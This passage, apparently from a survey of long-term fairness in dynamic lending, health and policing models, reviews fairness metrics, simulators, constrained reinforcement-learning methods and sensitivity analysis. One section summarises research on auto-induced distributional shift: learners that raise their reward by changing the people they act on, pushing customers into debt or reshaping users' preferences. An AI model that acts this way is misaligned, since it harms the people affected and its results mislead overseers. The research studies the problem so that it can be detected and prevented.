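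Yin and colleagues add up the squared gap from each round. Xu and colleagues object that this weights people differently depending on when they apply. In their example, one blue applicant and 100 red applicants apply to a bank in the first round, and the bank accepts none of them. In the second round, 100 blue applicants and one red applicant apply, and the bank accepts them all. The gap in selection rates is zero in each round, but over both rounds the bank has accepted 100 of 101 blue applicants and one of 101 red applicants.

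If the bank instead gives its only red loan to one of the 100 people in the first round, each group still gets the same number of loans, but the second-round gap becomes 100 percentage points. A bank that wants a low sum of gaps therefore has a reason to refuse red applicants when many of them apply and to accept them when few do.

Xu and colleagues instead divide each group's total benefit by its total need:

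$$\text{long-term benefit rate}_g = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t S_g(t)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t D_g(t)\big]}$$

For equal opportunity, the benefit S is the number of qualified people accepted in a round, and the need D is the number of qualified applicants. For equal selection rates, S is the number of people accepted and D is the number who apply. The measure of unfairness is the highest group rate minus the lowest. In the blue and red example without discounting, this difference is 99/101, or about 98 percentage points, whichever round contains the red loan.

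A final-state gap does not show how the population got there. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines long-term fairness as equal distributions of features between groups at a late stage of the process and separately requires fair decisions for the people who take part along the way. Even with both requirements, checking the level of the scores helps, because a bank can equalise two groups by making the better-off group worse off.

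The next table shows three measures for three invented lenders. For simplicity, the final gap is the last year's gap in true positive rates instead of a gap in features. The first lender is from the two-year example above, and the other two have 100 qualified applicants from each group every year. All gaps are in percentage points.

| True positive rates, A and B | Sum of yearly gaps | Gap in the final year | Gap over both years combined |
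|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50%, then 90% and 90% | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 90% and 50%, then 50% and 90% | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 90% and 30%, then 90% and 90% | 60 | 0 | 30 |

The second lender is unfair to one group in the first year and to the other in the second, but the two groups' combined rates are equal. That equality does not help a qualified applicant from B whom the lender refused in the first year, so the long-term benefit rate is most useful alongside the yearly rates.

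A bank can also get a higher combined rate by reducing need, which here means the number of qualified people. Suppose 100 people in B are qualified and the bank accepts 60 of them. Its refusals do so much damage that only 50 people are qualified the next year, and it accepts 45. The combined rate is 105/150, or 70%. Another bank accepts 60 and then 70 people from a group in which 100 stay qualified. Its rate is only 65%, although it made 25 more loans to qualified people. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't control need and suggest adding a separate term for need to the objective. The simplest safeguard for a lender is to report the number of qualified people next to the rate.

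The formula averages over all possible histories before it divides, so unfairness to different groups in different runs can cancel out. Suppose a fair coin toss at the start decides which of two groups gets every loan for the next ten years. The expected rates are equal, so the measured unfairness is zero, but every history is extremely unfair. A modeller should also calculate the gap within each run and report how it varies across runs.

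Some measures account for future improvement without a long simulation. Gohar and colleagues describe equal improvability, which compares the share of refused people in each group who could pass the classifier with a limited amount of effort. If the limit is 30 points, and 60% of refused applicants in group A but only 20% in group B are within that distance of the threshold, the gap is 40 percentage points. Another measure compares the average effort that refused people need, but a few people very far from the threshold can distort the average. Both measures cover only the next step, and both require an estimate of how hard it is for each group to improve.

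### Several institutions acting on the same people

Many outcomes depend on more than one decision-maker. A borrower has to get a loan approved, wait for the money and then manage the repayments, and a different department may control each stage. *MAFE* (Multi-Agent Fair Environments), by Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025), provides three environments for studying such systems. It appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

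| Environment | Decision-makers | Groups compared | Steps per run | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Loan approval, release of funds, debt management | Advantaged and disadvantaged borrowers | 400 | 0.13 seconds |
| Health care | Insurer, hospital, public planner | Four regions | 100 | 0.25 seconds |
| Education | University admissions, university budget, employers, public planner | Minority and majority students | 100 | 0.40 seconds |

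In the lending environment, the approval department sets a threshold, which can differ by group. Approved applicants join a queue, and a second department decides who gets the money first, because it can process only a limited number of loans per step. A borrower defaults after falling more than 10% behind for two steps in a row. A third department can reduce borrowers' instalments. Bias can therefore enter through waiting times or debt relief even if approvals are fair.

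The environments output raw counts at every step, such as the number of people who applied and the number approved in each group, so users can calculate either yearly gaps or rates over the whole run. Lazri and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, use whole-run rates. For health care, Lazri and colleagues take the standard deviation across the four regions. One very bad region raises the standard deviation less than it raises the gap between the highest and lowest regions. If mortality is 2% in three regions and 6% in the fourth, the standard deviation is 1.7 percentage points and the gap is 4.

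The starting populations come from real data, including loans of $1,000 to $40,000 from the company LendingClub. But Lazri and colleagues resampled the data to exaggerate the differences between groups, so the size of a gap in these simulations is weak evidence about real lenders. They also chose many of the transitions themselves. In the lending environment, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 100 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan therefore raises the score on average if the borrower's chance of repaying is above one half, compared with two thirds in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

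The researchers checked each environment by running it with and without an intervention on the same random seed, and repeated this for five seeds. Hospital beds, universal health insurance and public health spending all reduced mortality. In lending, 20% debt relief improved borrowers' qualification scores. These tests show that the software behaves as its designers intended, but they are not evidence that the policies work. Universal insurance was almost certain to help under the published settings, which give someone with a health score of 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 a 16% chance of becoming ill in each step with insurance and a 56% chance without it.

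Lazri and colleagues then trained all the decision-makers in each environment to pursue a shared objective. Their method runs the simulation once with each of 100 random sets of policy parameters, keeps the best 20% and draws the next 100 sets from around those. It repeats this 40 times. In the lending environment, that means 4,000 runs of 400 steps, or about 58 hours at the reported speed. Testing 20 versions of the assumptions with five seeds each would take about 240 days of computing time, although many of the simulations can run in parallel.

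In lending, the objective weighted six terms equally: profit, the overall approval rate, the default rate, and the gaps between groups in approvals, waiting times and defaults. Training all three departments together produced a higher score than training only one or using fixed rules. The approval department learned to accept nearly everyone, while the debt department adjusted instalments to limit defaults.

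This result comes partly from the objective, which rewards both a high approval rate and a small approval gap. Accepting everyone gives the highest possible approval rate and closes the gap. The fixed rules, tuned by searching for the best settings, also accepted everyone. A bank that cared only about profit might behave very differently.

Lazri and colleagues also varied the weight on fairness and found only a slight trade-off with the other goals, unless fairness was weighted much more heavily than those goals. Each point on their graphs averages three training runs, which is few for detecting small differences. The departments and institutions cooperate fully in these experiments. A real insurer may gain from a policy that costs the hospital money, and the researchers leave such conflicts to future work.

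Lazri and colleagues compared their training method with two common reinforcement-learning algorithms in the lending environment, and theirs did much better. In a simplified version, where each person's path through the system took a single step, all three methods improved steadily. The researchers attribute the difference in the full version to how the methods explore and to the long delays between decisions and results. But the two standard algorithms also received a fairness penalty at every step, so they were training for a different measure from the one used to rank the methods, which was based on rates over the whole run.

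## Training a decision policy inside the model

The simulations in the last section compared lending rules that someone had already chosen. A modeller can also search the same model for the rule that does best over many rounds. The bank then wants the highest total reward it can get while keeping a fairness gap Δ, such as the difference in selection rates, under a limit:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to a limit on } \Delta$$

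The limit can apply in every round, to the total over all rounds, or at equilibrium:

$$\Delta_t \le \omega \;\text{ for every } t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{H}\Delta_t \le C, \qquad \Delta(\mu_\pi) \le \omega$$

Here μ_π is the distribution in which the population settles under the policy π.

### Accepting a loss in the first year

Suppose 100 people from each group apply in each of two years. Everyone in group A repays with probability 0.9 in both years, so a loan to one of them earns £500 on average. People in group B start at 0.78, so a loan to one of them loses £100. Repaying raises a group B borrower's probability to 0.88, so their next loan would earn £400. Defaulting lowers it to 0.6, so their next loan would lose £1,000. The table ignores discounting and measures the gap in selection rates.

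| Bank | Limit on the gap | Year one | Year two | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | None | £50,000 | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Far-sighted | None | £40,000 | £81,200 | £121,200 |
| Far-sighted | 10 points in each year | £40,000 | £75,200 | £115,200 |
| Far-sighted | 20 points over both years | £40,000 | £80,200 | £120,200 |
| Myopic | 10 points in each year | £41,000 | £72,180 | £113,180 |

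The far-sighted bank lends to everyone in B, losing £10,000 in the first year and earning £31,200 in the second from the 78 who repaid. With a limit of 10 points in each year, it meets the second year's limit by refusing 12 reliable people from A, because lending to 12 of B's defaulters instead would cost twice as much.

The myopic bank also earns more with the limit. The limit forces it to lend to 90 more people in B, and those loans happen to pay off later. If people in B stayed at 0.78 whatever happened, the limit would cost the bank £18,000.

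Many algorithms replace the limit with a penalty ν for each percentage point of gap. In the second year, one more percentage point of gap lets the bank make one more loan in A, worth £500. If ν is below £500 a point, the bank breaks the limit, and if it is higher, the bank complies. If the right penalty isn't known in advance, an algorithm can raise ν whenever the gap exceeds the limit and lower it whenever the gap is below the limit.

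### Planning towards a chosen equilibrium

A bank that knows the transition function can calculate a policy before it lends to anyone. The method in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* has four steps:

1. Choose a target for the equilibrium, such as the highest profit with an equal-opportunity gap of at most 0.01.
2. For a candidate policy, calculate the chance that someone in group s moves from score x to score x′.
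3. Find the score distribution that these chances leave unchanged, and calculate the profit and the gap there.
4. Adjust the policy until it meets the target.

The chance in step 2 adds up over the possible decisions d and repayment outcomes y:

$$P_\pi(x' \mid x, s) = \sum_{d,y} \ell(y \mid x,s)\; \pi(d \mid x,s)\; g(x' \mid s,x,y,d)$$

where g is the assumed rule for how scores change and ℓ the probability of repaying or defaulting. The policy must also leave some route from every score to every other, and some chance of keeping the same score. These conditions guarantee that the population reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

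Suppose scores are either low or high. Everyone with a high score gets a loan, and a tenth of them drop to the low band each year. A loan moves a low scorer up with probability 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B, while people who are refused stay where they are. If the bank lends to half of A's low scorers and all of B's, a fifth of the low scorers in each group move up each year. Both groups then settle with two thirds of their members in the high band, and the gap between each group's current share and that level shrinks by 30% each year.

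The policy reaches equality partly by keeping A's share in the high band lower than it could be. If the bank lent to all of A's low scorers, 80% of A would end up in the high band. No lending policy can raise B above two thirds, so a target of 75% for both groups is impossible. The researchers consider such a finding useful because a policymaker can then look for a different target. However, the final share is a curved function of the lending rate, so a solver that improves one starting policy step by step can miss a solution. Failing to find a suitable policy doesn't prove that none exists.

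The researchers tested the method on FICO data with four score bands, a break-even probability of 0.8 and an assumed rule that only repaid loans change a score. All ten starting distributions led to the same final distribution. They compared the planned policy with a logistic regression retrained in every round with a fairness penalty, which achieved a small gap by lending to everyone. The planned policy ended about as fair as the regression and earned only slightly less than a short-term policy that ignored fairness. However, it had an advantage because it was computed from the true transitions.

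They also planned a policy for a non-profit lender that wants to make people as likely to repay as possible without losing money. For about 40 rounds this policy was fairer than the profit-maximising policy with the equal-opportunity limit, but then it became highly unfair, a change that a 40-round evaluation would have missed.

### Learning an unknown response from live decisions

Few lenders know how their customers will respond. Yin and colleagues therefore developed L-UCBFair, an algorithm that learns while it makes real decisions. It groups rounds into episodes of fixed length and repeats these steps:

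1. It uses all earlier rounds to estimate how much reward and how much fairness would follow from each pair of thresholds in each state.
2. It adds a bonus to both estimates where it has little data, which encourages it to try unfamiliar thresholds.
3. It divides the possible thresholds into regions, favours regions with a high value of reward plus ν times fairness, and picks thresholds at random within the chosen region.
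4. It raises ν if the estimated fairness of the episode is below the required level and lowers ν if it is above.

Yin and colleagues prove limits on two totals. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint, and distortion is the shortfall in fairness. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, neither grows faster than

$$H^2\sqrt{d^3 K}$$

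where H is the number of rounds in an episode, K the number of episodes and d the number of features that describe a state and its thresholds. The limit on the average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

This guarantee takes effect far too late to be useful to a bank. The loss in one episode cannot exceed H, so the bound is informative only once K exceeds roughly H²d³. With ten yearly rounds per episode and five features, that is 12,500 episodes, or 125,000 years. The algorithm may learn much faster than its worst case, but the bound gives customers no guarantee that it will. An episode that is fairer than required can also offset one that is less fair when distortion is calculated.

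The proof relies on the linear structure described earlier. In their experiments, Yin and colleagues trained a neural network in advance to find features that roughly have this structure, which presumably requires data that a new lender would not have.

They also tested R-TD3, which adapts a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm and has no such guarantee. It minimises a weighted sum of the loss and the gap, with a weight of t/H on the gap in round t. In a ten-year run, fairness gets 10% of the weight in the first year and all of it in the last, so early applicants have little protection.

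In one synthetic test, accepting more people made the population less qualified later. The reward was the share of the population that was both qualified and accepted. A myopic policy accepted many people and did well at first. L-UCBFair got less reward early on but raised qualification rates and had a lower average loss over 100 rounds. In the two-year lending example the bank pays for the investment, but here qualified people whom the policy refuses in the early rounds bear some of the burden.

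### Adding fairness terms to a policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods start with a policy that accepts each applicant with some probability, run it in a simulator and adjust the probabilities. The adjustment depends on each action's advantage, which is the action's long-run value minus the average value of the policy's actions in the same state. If lending is worth £500 and the average is £300, lending has an advantage of £200, so the policy becomes more likely to lend.

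Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, added fairness to this number. Their algorithm is POCAR, the comparison method in the experiments with selective labels. It replaces the advantage A with

$$A' = \beta_0 A + \beta_1 \min(0,\; \omega - \Delta_t) + \beta_2 \min(0,\; \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1})$$

The β₁ term penalises a gap above the limit ω. The β₂ term penalises an increase in the gap, but only when the gap is already above ω.

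Suppose ω is 0.05, the current gap is 0.12 and each β is 1. Lending has an advantage of 0.10 and would raise the gap to 0.15. Refusing has an advantage of −0.10 and would leave the gap unchanged.

| | Advantage | Penalty for the current gap | Penalty for an increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend | 0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Refuse | −0.10 | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

The β₁ penalty is the same for both decisions, because the current gap exists before the bank decides. In a basic policy-gradient update, such a penalty has no effect on average. It can affect training only through proximal policy optimisation's clipping and reuse of data. The β₂ penalty favours refusing, but it covers only the next round, so a loan gets no credit for narrowing the gap three years later.

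A fairness penalty in the reward would count later gaps, because an action's value includes all later rewards. Yu and colleagues rejected this option because someone would have to justify the weight on fairness and the learner might avoid the penalty in unintended ways. Their own method still needs three weights and a limit. They also argue that standard algorithms for constrained problems train slowly and may still break the limit after finite training. In simulations of lending, incident monitoring and vaccination, they report higher rewards and fewer fairness violations than earlier strategies.

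F-PPO, the algorithm in *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, uses different methods to make current decisions fair and to make scores equal later. To make current decisions fair, it can reverse individual decisions. In the lending test, it reverses a decision only if the opposite one would reduce the equal-opportunity gap over the last 300 rounds and the policy's probabilities for the two decisions differ by less than a threshold τ. If τ is 0.2, it can reverse a decision that the policy makes with probability 0.55, since 0.55 − 0.45 is only 0.10, but not one made with probability 0.9.

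When the goal is equal scores across groups, F-PPO measures how far one group's scores would have to move, on average, to match the other's. If half of group B would have to rise by two bands, the distance is 1. F-PPO raises the advantage when this distance shrinks and recent decisions are fair, and lowers it when the distance grows and recent decisions are unfair. In mixed cases it doesn't change the advantage.

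In the lending test, F-PPO and POCAR both kept the equal-opportunity gap below 0.1 and earned similar rewards. The distance between the groups' scores shrank under F-PPO and grew under POCAR. POCAR was trained for equal opportunity, so the result mainly confirms that equal opportunity by itself doesn't lead to equal scores.

F-PPO's restriction to close decisions also protects applicants less than it seems to. In the lending test, τ rises during training, passing 0.5 at about the 63rd iteration and 0.99 by the 350th. By then, the bank's treatment of other recent applicants can lead the algorithm to refuse someone whom the policy would accept with probability 0.99.

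### Separating a loan's direct effect from its delayed one

Lear and Zhang train a policy to reduce the gap between groups in their members' total gain in qualification. They also split that gap into parts, which shows how the policy produces it.

Suppose a score is either low or 10 points higher. A low scorer moves up with probability 0.6 after a loan and 0.2 after a refusal. A high scorer drops with probability 0.1 after a loan and 0.3 after a refusal. Everyone starts low, and for two rounds the bank lends to everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Members of A gain 7.8 points on average and members of B gain 3.0, so the gap is 4.8 points.

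Lear and Zhang imagine a third case, in which people's scores change from round to round as they do with loans, but each round's gain is calculated as if the bank had refused them. In A, the first round's gain is 2 points. At the start of the second round, 60% of the group has a high score and would lose 3 points on average after a refusal, while the other 40% would gain 2, so the average gain is −1. The total over both rounds is 1 point.

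| Part of A's gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the loans | 7.8 − 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Effect through the changed population | 1.0 − 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Gain without any loans | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Loans directly put group A 6.8 points ahead of group B. They also indirectly reduce that lead by 2 points, because more people in group A now have high scores that they can lose.

The direct effect depends on how much each borrower benefits. In the example, a loan adds 4 points to a low scorer's expected gain and 2 points to a high scorer's. One version of Lear and Zhang's algorithm adds a penalty when people in different groups would benefit equally from a loan but have different chances of getting one. In three lending simulations, the algorithm produced smaller gaps in total gain, with or without this penalty, than ordinary proximal policy optimisation, POCAR or the long-term part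 of F-PPO. The penalty tended to reduce profit.

Training changed the direct effect much more than the delayed one. These algorithms seem to change who gets a loan more easily than they correct inequality that arises from how earlier loans affected people.

### The Eutopia lending simulator

Palit and colleagues built Eutopia to compare learners in a population whose willingness to apply depends on past approvals. Eutopia has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth is based on the census data described earlier. Loans average about $30,000. The lender earns 18% on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount on a default, so it breaks even at a default probability of about 15.3%. Default probabilities range from 5% for the wealthiest people in each group to 25% for the poorest. They average 15%, so a lender that accepts everyone barely makes a profit.

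A repaid loan adds 17% of its value to the borrower's wealth. Men start out $13,200 wealthier on average, and the wealthier group applies for loans more often, so equal treatment widens the wealth gap.

The paper compares three learners. Ordinary policy gradient treats the population's behaviour as fixed. Performative policy gradient also calculates how a change in the policy would alter later wealth and applications. The third, soft actor-critic, is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that doesn't model this response. It appears in an appendix.

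Each learner had either an outcome goal, based on the groups' average wealth, or a decision goal, based on the share of creditworthy applicants accepted. The goal could be to raise the sum of the two groups' figures, raise the lower figure or reduce the gap between them. Every run had 1,000 training episodes and 3,000 deployment episodes of 200 rounds each. Palit and colleagues repeated each run with ten random seeds. The table shows results for the learners whose goal was to reduce the gap, with money in units of $1,000.

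| Learner | Goal besides profit | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performative | None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Performative | Equal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Performative | Equal wealth, adjustable weight | 1.30 | 72 | 1.06 |
| Performative | Equal wealth, fixed weight | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Ordinary policy gradient | Equal wealth, adjustable weight | 0.37 | 745 | 0.19 |
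| Soft actor-critic | Equal wealth, adjustable weight | 5.26 | 8 | 0.97 |
| Rule that approves everyone | None | 1.13 | 3,263 | 10.2 |

The equal-opportunity goal barely changed the result. The learner satisfied it early, the weight on fairness fell almost to zero, and the learner went back to maximising profit. It accepted about 65% of applications from each group, but men submitted 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million. By the end, 24% of men and 21% of women had never received a loan.

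A goal of equal wealth continues to influence the learner throughout training, because the wealth gap reopens whenever the learner stops accounting for the goal. Nearly everyone received loans under this goal. Other outcome goals worked much less well. When the performative learner was trained to raise the poorer group's wealth, women overtook men and the gap reached 3,082 in their favour.

These results support measuring the outcome the lender wants to equalise. They give weaker support to Palit and colleagues' other conclusion, that long-term equity requires a learner that models the population's response. The paper's main comparison gives the performative learner a fixed weight on equal wealth and the ordinary learner an adjustable one. When both weights are adjustable, the performative learner still does better, but its profit falls from 4.91 to 1.30 million units.

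Soft actor-critic had a higher profit and a smaller wealth gap than either performative version. Palit and colleagues prefer ordinary policy gradient as the baseline because soft actor-critic settled on nearly the same cut-off under most goals. That is a good reason not to use soft actor-critic to compare goals, but its result shows that a learner can close the wealth gap in this simulator without modelling how people respond.

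The performative learner also has information that a bank would lack, because it calculates its updates from a simplified copy of the simulator's own rules. The training reward for both policy-gradient learners uses every applicant's true default probability, even for those the lender refuses. Selective labels therefore don't affect their training as they would affect a real bank's.

Some of the equality comes from averaging, because men finished ahead in some runs and women in others, and these differences partly cancel in the figure of 72. The average gap within a run was 252. When Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of the population's response, that average rose to 1,201, with a standard deviation of 1,193. When they doubled the starting gap instead, the average rose to 673.

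The deployment period is also very long, at 600,000 rounds, or more than 1,600 years if a round is a day. A bank that replaces its system every few years would see only the beginning of these trends. Because each person's default probability is fixed, Eutopia can't test whether loans that lose money now produce more reliable borrowers later, as they do in the two-year example.

### Profiting from changes in the customers

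A lender in Eutopia can increase its profit by making people apply more often. The calculation that justifies a helpful investment can also justify a harmful one. Suppose a customer who pays off a credit card every month earns the bank £100 a year, while one who carries debt from month to month earns it £300. An introductory offer costs £50 and has a 20% chance of permanently turning the first sort of customer into the second. With γ at 0.9, the expected later gain is

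$$0.9 \times 0.2 \times \frac{300 - 100}{1 - 0.9} = £360$$

A policy trained on long-run profit would make the offer. A myopic policy would not.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. Such a change can be good, as when a collision warning leads to fewer collisions. But a learner may also improve its score by changing people in a way that its designers never intended. In lending, a classifier that is rewarded for correct refusals can have an incentive to do this, because it can become more accurate as people become less qualified.

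Setting γ to zero seems to remove the incentive to change people, because any gain from doing so comes in later rewards. It also removes the reason to make helpful investments. In the two-year example, an unconstrained myopic bank gives up £21,200 and B's borrowers never improve.

Krueger and colleagues found that the incentive can return even when γ is zero. In one test, an agent chooses in each round whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in that round and raises it by one point in the next, so a myopic agent should never cooperate. Simple myopic learners behaved as expected. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on immediate reward, but the selection favoured those that had cooperated earlier, and cooperation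 often spread.

A bank could do the same by accident. Suppose every branch trains its own myopic classifier, and each year head office copies the classifiers from the most profitable branches. Classifiers that push customers into long-term debt raise their branches' later profits, so head office copies them, even though no branch trained its classifier to do this.

Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates a value for each action, also failed the test, even without this kind of selection. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with γ at zero. An agent that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate at the same time as it receives the benefit of having cooperated before, so it overestimates the value of cooperating.

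Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. Several learners train in separate copies of the environment and switch copies every round, so the changes one learner makes benefit a different learner. This brought most results in the simple tests close to those of ordinary myopic learners, although one setting with ten learners still produced up to 20% cooperation.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulation of a news recommender. The researchers programmed the simulated users to become more interested in articles similar to those they were shown, and to come back more often when the recommendations suited them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also changed the users faster. Because the users' reactions were built in, the experiment shows that a training method can strengthen the shift in users, but it does not measure how large that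 shift is on real platforms.

To use context swapping, a bank would need branches with separate customers and would have to keep moving classifiers between them. Customers would face rules that kept changing, and no classifier would be rewarded for helping them over several years. Hiding the incentive also doesn't prevent accidental harm, because a myopic bank's decisions may still push people into debt even though it has no reason to do so.

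The bank could instead keep the long horizon and add a limit on customers' debt. Such a limit covers only the harms its designers foresee, and Krueger and colleagues consider it impractical to put a value on every possible side effect. Customer satisfaction ratings are also a flawed reward, because a policy can raise them by changing what customers want.

Unlike context swapping, performative policy gradient, which Palit and colleagues applied in 2026, deliberately uses the population's response. A modeller who trains this way could adapt Lear and Zhang's method to calculate how much of the bank's profit comes from changes in customers. In the two-year example, the bank loses £10,000 on its first loans to B and earns £31,200 from borrowers who have become more reliable. With the credit-card offer, it loses £50 and expects to earn £360 from customers who have gone into debt. Both policies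 look like good investments in the bank's accounts, so the modeller also has to record what happened to the customers.

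## Testing whether the model can be believed

A policy trained inside a model can earn a high reward by exploiting a mistake in the model. If the model wrongly sets the harm of default to borrowers at zero, the trained bank will lend to people whom its loans hurt, and the simulation will record this as a success. Before anyone acts on such a result, the modeller should reproduce cases with known answers, vary the assumed numbers, try a rival transition function, predict data not used to build the model, and compare the predictions with a system in use. The later checks take more work and provide more evidence about the real world.

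### Cases with known answers

After testing the code on one group under a fixed threshold, the modeller can also run it without feedback. If decisions change nobody, two groups that start out the same should stay the same under a common threshold, apart from chance differences. If a larger gap opens, something other than the decisions is causing it. Dankloff and colleagues' simulation would fail this test, because it improves one group's features faster than the other's whatever the bank does. Putting an equilibrium back into the formula should also return the same value, but the mean of 0.976 in Williams and Kolter's example changes.

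A model that passes these tests does what its designer intended. The designer's assumptions may still be wrong.

### Varying the assumptions with FairSense

Yining She and colleagues built *FairSense*, a software tool that tests many versions of a model to find which assumptions matter most. The developer lists possible values for everything the organisation controls, such as the lending rule, and for everything it doesn't, such as the effect of a default on a credit score. A configuration is one choice of value for each item.

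For each configuration, the tool simulates a fixed number of steps and saves a trace, which records the inputs, the decisions and the population at every step. The changes are random, so it repeats the simulation until

$$\frac{1.96\, s}{\bar y \sqrt{m}} < 0.05$$

where m is the number of traces so far, ȳ their average unfairness and s the standard deviation. This aims to put the estimated average within 5% of the true one, with 95% confidence. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the average, it takes 16 traces. The rule is not designed to catch rare events, and in the lending study the tool ran only about nine traces per configuration.

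For the sensitivity analysis, the researchers scored each trace by its largest gap minus its starting gap. The tool then fitted a regression with a term for each parameter and each pair of parameters, and calculated how much of the variation in unfairness each term explained.

| | Lending | Opioid risk scores | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Measure of unfairness | Gap in selection rates between Black and white applicants | Gap in average risk score between women and men | Differences between districts in predicted hotspots |
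| Average change during the simulation | Up 3.2 percentage points | From 0.25% to 2.9% | From 0.7% to 21.5% |
| Most influential parameter | Lending rule (77% of the variation) | Type of prediction model (97%) | Share of incidents discovered outside hotspots (69%) |

In the lending study, the bank either maximised profit alone or did so while satisfying equal opportunity. Repaying a loan raised a borrower's credit score by 8 to 20 points and defaulting lowered it by 16 to 40, so the repayment probability at which the expected change in score is zero ranged from 44% to 83%. Unfairness grew less when the bank maximised profit alone, and the researchers conclude that this rule is fairer in the long term.

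That conclusion depends on measuring the increase in the gap instead of its size. Suppose one bank has a gap of 40 percentage points every year, while another starts at 10 points and ends at 20. The first bank scores zero and the second scores 10, although the second treats the groups more equally throughout.

The opioid study concerns software that US doctors and pharmacists use to judge a patient's risk of addiction. A patient with a high score may get too little pain relief, visit more doctors to obtain it and end up with a higher score. The researchers simulated this with hospital records and a prediction model from earlier research, not the commercial software itself. The gap between women and men grew much more with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, than with a neural network. Varying the cut-off, the score at which doctors acted, from 0.3 to 0.7 had almost no effect.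 A developer who trusted the simulation would therefore spend more time choosing the model than the cut-off.

In the policing study, officers went to the 50 places with the highest predicted crime. They discovered 80–100% of incidents around these hotspots and 20–50% elsewhere. Discovering more incidents elsewhere made the allocation of police fairer.

A parameter can also look unimportant because the modeller varied it too little. If its effect is linear, doubling its range quadruples the variance it explains. The range should therefore come from evidence where possible. For example, Karlan and Zinman estimated from an experiment that the effect of a loan on keeping a job was between 9 and 33 percentage points, so a modeller who uses their estimate should test that whole interval.

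Testing every combination of parameter values can take a long time, so the tool can instead test a sample in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. For lending, this cut the number of configurations from 768 to 33 and the time from 2.3 hours to six minutes, and the ranking of the parameters was similar. For policing, it cut the time from about 119 hours to 40.

The researchers say they did not validate the simulations against the real world. They note that their lending and policing results agree with those of Liu and colleagues and Ensign and colleagues. But they took their assumptions about how people and records change from the same literature, so the agreement shows that the simulations reproduce known cases and gives little new evidence about lenders or police.

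### Reporting the range over which a conclusion holds

A sensitivity analysis is most useful when it gives the values at which the conclusion changes. One claim to test is that equal selection rates leave group B with a higher average score than profit maximisation does. In the earlier example with B split into five equal parts, a repaid loan added 75 points and the profit-maximising bank accepted 20% of B. Equal selection rates raised this to 40% if B was half of the population and to 90% if B was 18% of it. The claim is true as long as a default lowers the borrower's score by fewer points than the table shows.

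| Points lost after a refusal | Limit if B is half of the population | Limit if B is 18% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 94 |
| 30 | 275 | 162 |
| 50 | 342 | 207 |

Liu and colleagues assumed that a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points. At that value, equal selection rates help B in every row if B is half of the population. If B is 18%, they help only if a refusal lowers an applicant's score by more than about 25 points. Reporting this result would show the bank that it should next measure how much a refusal lowers scores.

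### Rival formulas and unseen data

Changing the numbers in a formula can't show that the formula itself is wrong. Suppose a year of lending raises group B's qualification rate from 50% to 55%. The two-group model described earlier and a model in which each year of lending adds five points both fit that year perfectly. The first predicts about 63% after five years, because the rate levels off, and the second predicts 75%.

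If the bank would choose the same policy under both models, it doesn't need to know which is right. But the choice of policy can depend on the formula, as it did when loans harmed people's qualifications instead of improving them. In that case, the modeller has to report both results or find data that can distinguish the models.

In the second year, the predictions are 58% and 60%. With 1,000 people, the observed rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the bank couldn't tell the models apart even if it knew who was qualified. In the third year, the predictions are 60% and 65%, and the data would probably show which model is closer. This comparison works only if the modeller hasn't used the third year's data to adjust the models.

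The best test period is one in which the bank changed its threshold, because the model is meant to predict the effect of such a change. Holding out a random tenth of the first year's records would not help, since both models fit that year. The modeller should also compare the model's errors with those of a simple forecast that nothing will change. If the model does no better than that forecast, it has failed, even if its errors are small.

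Results from one place may not hold in another. Early concern about predictive policing drew on a simulation by Lum and Isaac that used drug-crime data from Oakland and sent too many police to minority neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used all crime records from Baltimore for 2019–2020. It also found feedback loops over 300 simulated days, but they sent police mostly to white neighbourhoods, especially downtown. A feedback loop can therefore favour or burden either group, depending on the records it starts with. The two simulations differ in both the city and the crimes they include, so comparing them can't show which difference reversed the result.

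### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses a randomised trial of a real policing system. The trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map showed boxes chosen by either an algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles, using data on reported crimes, not arrests.

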